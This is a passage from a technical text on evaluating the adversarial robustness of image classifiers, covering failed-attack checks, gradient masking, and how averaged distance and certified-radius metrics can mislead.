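Scionis and colleagues also compared the attacks over the whole curve of accuracy against budget, and the largest ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models under ℓ∞ and on 12 under ℓ2. AutoAttack doesn't return distances, so they ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Under ℓ∞, most differences in their index are below one percentage point, and the straight lines may account for some of them.

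These comparisons provide little evidence about masking, because every attack in the ensembles uses gradients. Such attacks can miss every error, as FAB did on the k-winners network. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. They note that others could add gradient-free attacks, since the method needs only a distance for each image.

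### Signs that an attack has failed

An evaluator can often tell that an attack has failed without knowing the model's true robustness. Most of the checks below come from Athalye and colleagues, who stated them for accuracy and success rates. The last column applies them to distances.

| Change to the test | Accuracy under attack | Distances |
|---|---|---|
| Allow very large perturbations | must fall to zero | must be finite for every input |
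| Add steps or restarts | must not keep falling | must not keep getting shorter |
| Add an attack without gradients | should hardly fall | should hardly get shorter |
| Adapt the attack to the defence | should hardly fall | should hardly get shorter |

The check with large perturbations is the most clear-cut. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into the same uniform grey, for which the model can give only one answer. On ten equally common classes, its robust accuracy is therefore at most 10%. An attack that leaves 40% of the images correctly classified at this budget has failed. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so only a model that always gives the same answer can keep any accuracy.

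Accuracy must also never rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget permits everything that a smaller one does. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports a case where accuracy did rise at a larger budget, under a strong gradient attack on a VGG-16 network. An evaluator can correct such a curve by counting every success at a smaller budget as a success at the larger ones. The evaluator should also report the original curve, because the corrected one no longer shows that the attack missed possible successes.

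The MNIST network's accuracy under ℓ2 attack clearly fails the check on steps and restarts. At a budget of 2.0, it fell from 79.6% to 67.4% and then 59.8% as the number of PGD runs rose from 1 to 10 to 100. The accuracy of a network defended with clean logit pairing fell from 62.4% after one run to 4.1% after 10,000, while a single run of the Square Attack reduced it to 6.1%. On I3, by contrast, the ensemble's result had almost settled, at 15.7% after 8,000 passes and 15.5% after 12,000. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how long the attack took to settle. They add that a defence is not more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

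Accuracy that stays the same as the attack takes more steps can still overstate robustness. If the gradient is exactly zero, the attack never leaves its starting point, and accuracy after 10,000 steps is the same as after ten, so evaluators also need attacks that work without gradients. An attacker with full access can do everything that one with less access can, so if the weaker attacker does better, the stronger one searched badly. The thermometer model with adversarial training showed this sign before anyone broke it. Its developers' direct attack left 80% accuracy, but images made on a different network reduced it to 67%. It is also suspicious if a single gradient step beats many small ones, or if 100,000 random perturbations turn up errors that a gradient attack missed.

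A narrow win for a gradient-free attack doesn't prove that the model masks its gradients. The Square Attack lowered the accuracy of an MNIST network trained with TRADES to 92.58%, compared with the previous best result of 93.33%. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, it also beat the other attacks in AutoAttack on all nine MNIST models in a later test. A loss for a gradient-free attack isn't reassuring either. SignHunter left 95.9% of the images correctly classified on a network that the Square Attack reduced to 16.7% accuracy, because SignHunter tries only a small part of the perturbations that an ℓ2 budget allows.

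Adapting the attack takes the most work, because it means finding out why the standard attacks fail on a particular defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues that standard attacks with their default settings are insufficient, since their designers tuned them on earlier defences. It asks developers to try as hard as they can to break their own defence once it is complete. If they then change the defence, they have to adapt the attack again.

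### What no check can prove

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls robustness a "negative goal" because a developer would have to show that no attack works. Each check can expose a particular kind of failure, but passing them all doesn't show that no stronger attack exists. For example, AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack but still overestimated I3's accuracy by at least 4.8 points.

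Even a developer who adapts the attack to the defence may miss a stronger attack. *RobustBench* cites a study of published defences whose developers had tested them with adaptive attacks. New adaptive attacks still broke many of these defences.

Even extensive random testing can miss rare errors. A system that fails on average once in a billion random trials has only a 0.1% chance of failing even once in a million trials. An attack is much better at finding rare errors because it searches for them, but when it finds none, nobody knows how much of the input space it has effectively covered.

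Exact calculation would give the true values, but it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. For a large network without a useful certificate, the true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere between zero and the lowest accuracy measured under any attack, and the true mean squared perturbation could be anywhere between zero and the value calculated from the shortest distances found so far.

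## What averaging hides about fragile inputs

Averaging can make the more fragile model look more robust, even when every minimal perturbation is known exactly. In the invented example, model B's mean squared perturbation is five times model A's, but its accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is only one fifth of model A's.

Input 5 causes this reversal. Model B's squared distances add up to 9.14, and input 5 contributes 9 of that, or over 98%. If B misclassified inputs 2, 3 and 4 without any attack, its clean accuracy would fall from 80% to 20%, but its mean squared perturbation would fall only from 1.828 to 1.8.

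| Summary | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared perturbation | 0.36 | 1.828 | B |
| Mean length | 0.6 | 0.72 | B |
| Median length | 0.6 | 0.2 | A |
| Shortest length | 0.6 | 0 | A |
| Accuracy at 0.5 | 100% | 20% | A |

Squaring makes such reversals easier. B has the higher mean length only if input 5 is more than 2.4 away from an error, but it has the higher mean square once that distance exceeds about 1.29. Squaring also rewards improvements to safe inputs more than equal improvements to fragile ones. Moving input 5 from 3.0 to 3.1 would add 0.122 to B's mean square, about 20 times the 0.006 added by moving input 2 from 0.1 to 0.2. A developer who wants a higher score therefore gains most by improving the input that is already the safest.

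### Averages over successful attacks

If the evaluator averages only over successful attacks, the model itself affects which inputs count. Suppose an attack searches up to an ℓ2 distance of 1 and otherwise reports a failure. A developer retrains a model, and every input becomes harder to break:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Input 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
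| Input 3 | 0.7 | 1.2 (attack fails) |
| Input 4 | 0.8 | 1.4 (attack fails) |
| Input 5 | 0.9 | 1.6 (attack fails) |
| Accuracy at a budget of 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Mean square, all inputs | 0.446 | 1.282 |
| Mean square, successful attacks only | 0.446 | 0.225 |

The true mean square nearly triples, but the reported one halves because the three inputs that improved most have dropped out of the average, leaving the two most fragile.

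*Robustness metrics*, the documentation for the testing package RobustCheck, defines the package's average ℓ0 and ℓ2 distances over successfully perturbed images only. The package also reports how many attacks succeeded and failed, and on which images. In the example, a reader would see the successes fall from five to two and know that the averages cover different inputs. Comparing only inputs 1 and 2, which the attack breaks both times, gives a mean square of 0.145 before retraining and 0.225 after. The increase correctly indicates an improvement, but this comparison leaves out most of it.

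### Measured distributions of distance

Published measurements often give little more than an average. In *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, Bell (2024) plotted histograms of distortion, the root mean square change per feature, for two networks. The mean was 0.089 over 900 adversarial examples for a small MNIST network and 0.0107 over 112 examples for VGG16 on ImageNet. Bell takes the difference as evidence that much subtler changes can fool ImageNet networks. But the text gives no median or measure of skew for either histogram, and the means don't show how many images were misclassified at a small fraction of the typical distortion.

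Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) studied the shape of such distributions directly in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. They used a verifier, a program that can prove that no perturbation within a given ℓ∞ budget causes an error. For each image, they searched in steps of 0.002 for the largest budget at which the proof succeeded. They tested 12 MNIST networks without adversarial training on 100 training and 100 test images, leaving out any that a network misclassified from the start. In 2.6% of cases the verifier ran out of time or memory, which made the result less precise.

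For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the distances follow a bell curve. Such a distribution is skewed, with a long tail of large distances. If the logarithms have mean μ and standard deviation s, then

median = e^μ

mean = median × e^(s²/2)

mean square = median² × e^(2s²)

A wider spread therefore raises the mean square even if the median stays the same. Here are two invented models with log-normal distances:

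| | Narrow spread (s = 0.3) | Wide spread (s = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Mean distance | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Mean square | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Distance within which 5% of inputs fail | 0.37 | 0.13 |

The model with the wide spread has twice the mean squared perturbation, although its median is lower and its most fragile inputs fail at much smaller perturbations. A reversal like the one between A and B can therefore occur without an extreme outlier.

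The evidence for the log-normal shape is limited. With about 100 images, the test normally rejects a distribution only if the measured curve differs from it by about 14 percentage points at some point. The test is also least sensitive at the two ends, where the most fragile and most secure inputs are. An earlier study by J. Liu and colleagues found that approximate distances for some networks seemed to follow a normal distribution, which has no skew. Bosman and colleagues found that most distributions were not log-normal after adversarial training, so the result mainly applies to undefended networks.

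Two of the 12 networks show a real reversal. The one called relu_4_1024 has the highest median distance. It also has the highest average, according to Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*. The one called net has the largest minimum. These are their accuracies on the training images that each got right before any perturbation:

| Network | ℓ∞ budget 0.012 | ℓ∞ budget 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
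| net | 100% | 49% |
| relu_4_1024 | 93% | 66% |

At the smaller budget, the network with the highest average fails on about seven images in 100, while the other fails on none.

An average also doesn't show which inputs are fragile, and these can differ from one network to another. Bosman and colleagues ranked the same images by distance for each network and compared the rankings, with a correlation of 1 meaning identical order. The correlation averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images across all pairs of networks, but it was only 0.18 and 0.13 for net and relu_4_1024. Replacing one of these two networks with the other would make some images more robust and others more fragile. Fragility can also differ between classes. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found significant differences between the distance distributions of different digits in most of the cases they tested.

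### The dispute over average certified radius

Researchers who work on certified defences have a similar dispute about averages. Randomized smoothing, the method that takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, certifies a radius of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer. Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 gives 0 and 0.99 gives 2.3. The average certified radius is the mean of R over the test set, counting 0 for images the smoothed classifier misclassifies.

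Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using this average. Their theorem that a constant answer can reach any average radius depends on how evaluators estimate p. If all N noisy copies get the same answer, the evaluator can't conclude that p is 1, only that it is at least α^(1/N), with confidence 1 − α. This bound approaches 1 as N grows, so the radius grows without limit. With K classes, a classifier that always names the most common class is right on at least one image in K. Its average radius is therefore at least

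(σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

Sun and colleagues compare such a classifier with one that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. Their example has two equally common classes, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies per image | Constant answer | Right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice as the number of copies grows, and the constant classifier stays ahead beyond 200 copies. With the usual 100,000 copies, the constant classifier scores about 1.9, while the other cannot exceed 1.28.

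The theorem matters less on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. With σ at 0.5 and 100,000 copies of each image, a constant classifier would average about 0.19, while simple training on noisy images reaches 0.56. The constant classifier would need more than 10⁵⁰ copies of each image to reach 0.76, the paper's best average at that noise level.

A more practical objection is that the average increases far more with progress on easy images than on hard ones. With σ at 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7 to an image's radius, as much as raising p from 0 to 0.76. Raising it from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing. Sun and colleagues found a matching bias in training when they measured the average size of the gradients that images produce for the network's parameters, which indicates how much the images influence training. The average gradient of easy images (p above 0.5) was 0.45 times that of hard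 ones with simple noise training, and 4.28 times with CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest average radius on CIFAR-10.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether favouring easy images is enough to get a high average. They changed simple noise training on CIFAR-10 in three ways.

1. After 60 or 70 of the 150 passes through the data, they discarded training images for which the network still got too few noisy copies right. This removed 20% of the images at σ = 0.5 and 42% at σ = 1.
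2. They trained more often on the remaining images with larger certified radii.
3. They adjusted the random noise, without changing its length, towards a point where the network errs. Easy images then still produced useful gradients.

At σ = 0.5, the certified accuracies at different radii were as follows:

| Training | Average radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple noise training | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
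| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Favouring easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The method with the highest average has the lowest accuracy at radii of 0 and 0.25. Its lead over CAT-RS is negligible here, since three runs gave a mean of 0.759 with a standard deviation of 0.001. At σ = 1 it leads clearly, with 0.844 compared with 0.815. On ImageNet, a version without the second change achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's gain over simple noise training.

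This is strong evidence that a model can get a high average while neglecting hard inputs. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition model that scores well but never learns certain faces. The newer methods are still useful, especially if users choose the noise level to suit the radius they need. At a radius of 1.5, simple noise training then certifies 13.1% of the images, CAT-RS 27.1% and the method that favours easy images 29.0%. At 0.25, the figures are much closer, at 66.7%, 68.1% and 69.1%. Simple noise training leads only at a radius of 0, with 81.3% compared with 76.3% and 76.6%. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress.

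Sun and colleagues propose two replacements for the average. If everyone uses the same number of noisy copies and the same confidence level, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across all noise levels. Otherwise, they recommend reporting the distribution of p over the images, which lets anyone calculate certified accuracy for other settings without rerunning the model. For example, at σ = 1, certifying a radius of 0.5 with 100 copies and 99% confidence requires p to be at least 0.81. Their own model meets this requirement on 31.6% of the images, so its expected certified accuracy is 31.6%.

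One model then counts as better only if a larger share of its images reaches each threshold from 0.5 to 1, so many pairs of models can't be ranked. Simple noise training does best at thresholds from 0.5 to about 0.65 for all three noise levels, so none of the newer methods counts as better than it.

The criticism applies only partly to mean squared perturbation. In average certified radius, the bias towards easy images comes from converting p into a distance. With 100,000 copies, no image can add more than about 3.8σ to the sum. Mean squared perturbation doesn't involve p, but it squares the distances and has no such limit, so a single input can dominate it, as input 5 does.

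### Medians, quantiles and caps

The median is the simplest alternative to the mean. It ranks A (0.6) above B (0.2), and would do so however large the distance for input 5 was. But it ignores how fragile the lower half of the inputs is. A model with distances of 0, 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 has a higher median than A, although it misclassifies two of the five inputs without any attack.

A low quantile of the distances describes the fragile inputs. Kielhöfer and colleagues propose a robustness margin, the largest budget at which a chosen share of inputs remains correctly classified. For a share of 95%, the margin is the 5% quantile. They argue that users find it easier to set a tolerable error rate than a perturbation budget.

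However, a low quantile depends on few inputs. Among 200 images, only about ten lie below the 5% quantile, and the 95% confidence interval that Kielhöfer and colleagues use runs from the fifth-shortest distance to the 17th-shortest. In their tests on three MNIST networks, they needed at least 200 images to reliably identify the more robust of two networks. Assuming a log-normal distribution reduced this to about 100, but that assumption is doubtful for adversarially trained networks. They also found net and relu_4_1024 equally robust at the 5% quantile, using a sample of up to 1,000 images. The difference between the two at a budget of 0.012 may therefore be partly due to the smaller sample in that comparison.

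The robustness margin also leaves out inputs that the model misclassifies before any attack, so a reader needs the clean accuracy as well. If these inputs counted as margins of 0, the 5% quantile would be 0 for any model that misclassifies more than 5% of unaltered inputs, including the RobustBench leader, which misclassifies 6.3%.

The evaluator can also cap the distances, counting any distance above a limit as the limit. With a cap of 1, the mean square is 0.36 for A and 0.228 for B. In the retraining example it rises from 0.446 to 0.69, as it should, and each of the three failed attacks counts as a distance of 1. But the evaluator has to choose the cap, and with any cap above about 1.29, B again scores higher than A.

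Dropping the large distances instead of capping them brings back the selection problem. Kielhöfer and colleagues describe one such measure, the "adversarial severity" of Bastani and colleagues, which averages only the distances below a chosen limit. With a limit of 1, retraining lowers the model's severity from 0.62 to 0.45, although every input has become safer. Bastani and colleagues also define an adversarial frequency, the share of inputs that fail within the limit. Retraining lowers it from 100% to 40%, so a reader who has both numbers can see the improvement.

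Reporting accuracy beside mean squared perturbation shows the conflict between A and B, but it doesn't settle which model is better. It can also miss differences between models. Suppose one model has distances of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, and another has 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. Both have a clean accuracy of 100%, an accuracy of 80% at a budget of 0.5 and a mean square of 0.346, but the second model's most fragile input is only a quarter as far from an error as the first model's.

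### When total effort is limited

An average is the right summary if the attacker's total effort is limited and the attacker can't choose the inputs. If someone has to get a fixed set of images past a filter, and the effort for each image is its squared distance, input 5 does make B harder to defeat. An attacker who can choose the images will break B's fragile ones first, as the attacker with an average budget did.

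For most real attackers, however, the number of queries is a more realistic measure of difficulty than squared pixel distance, since someone attacking an online classifier may have to pay for each query or risk detection. RobustCheck also reports the average number of queries, but again only for successful attacks, which leaves out the queries used in failed ones. If 80 attacks succeed after 1,000 queries each and 20 fail after 10,000 each, the attacker makes 280,000 queries in total, or 3,500 per success, while the average over successful attacks is only 1,000.
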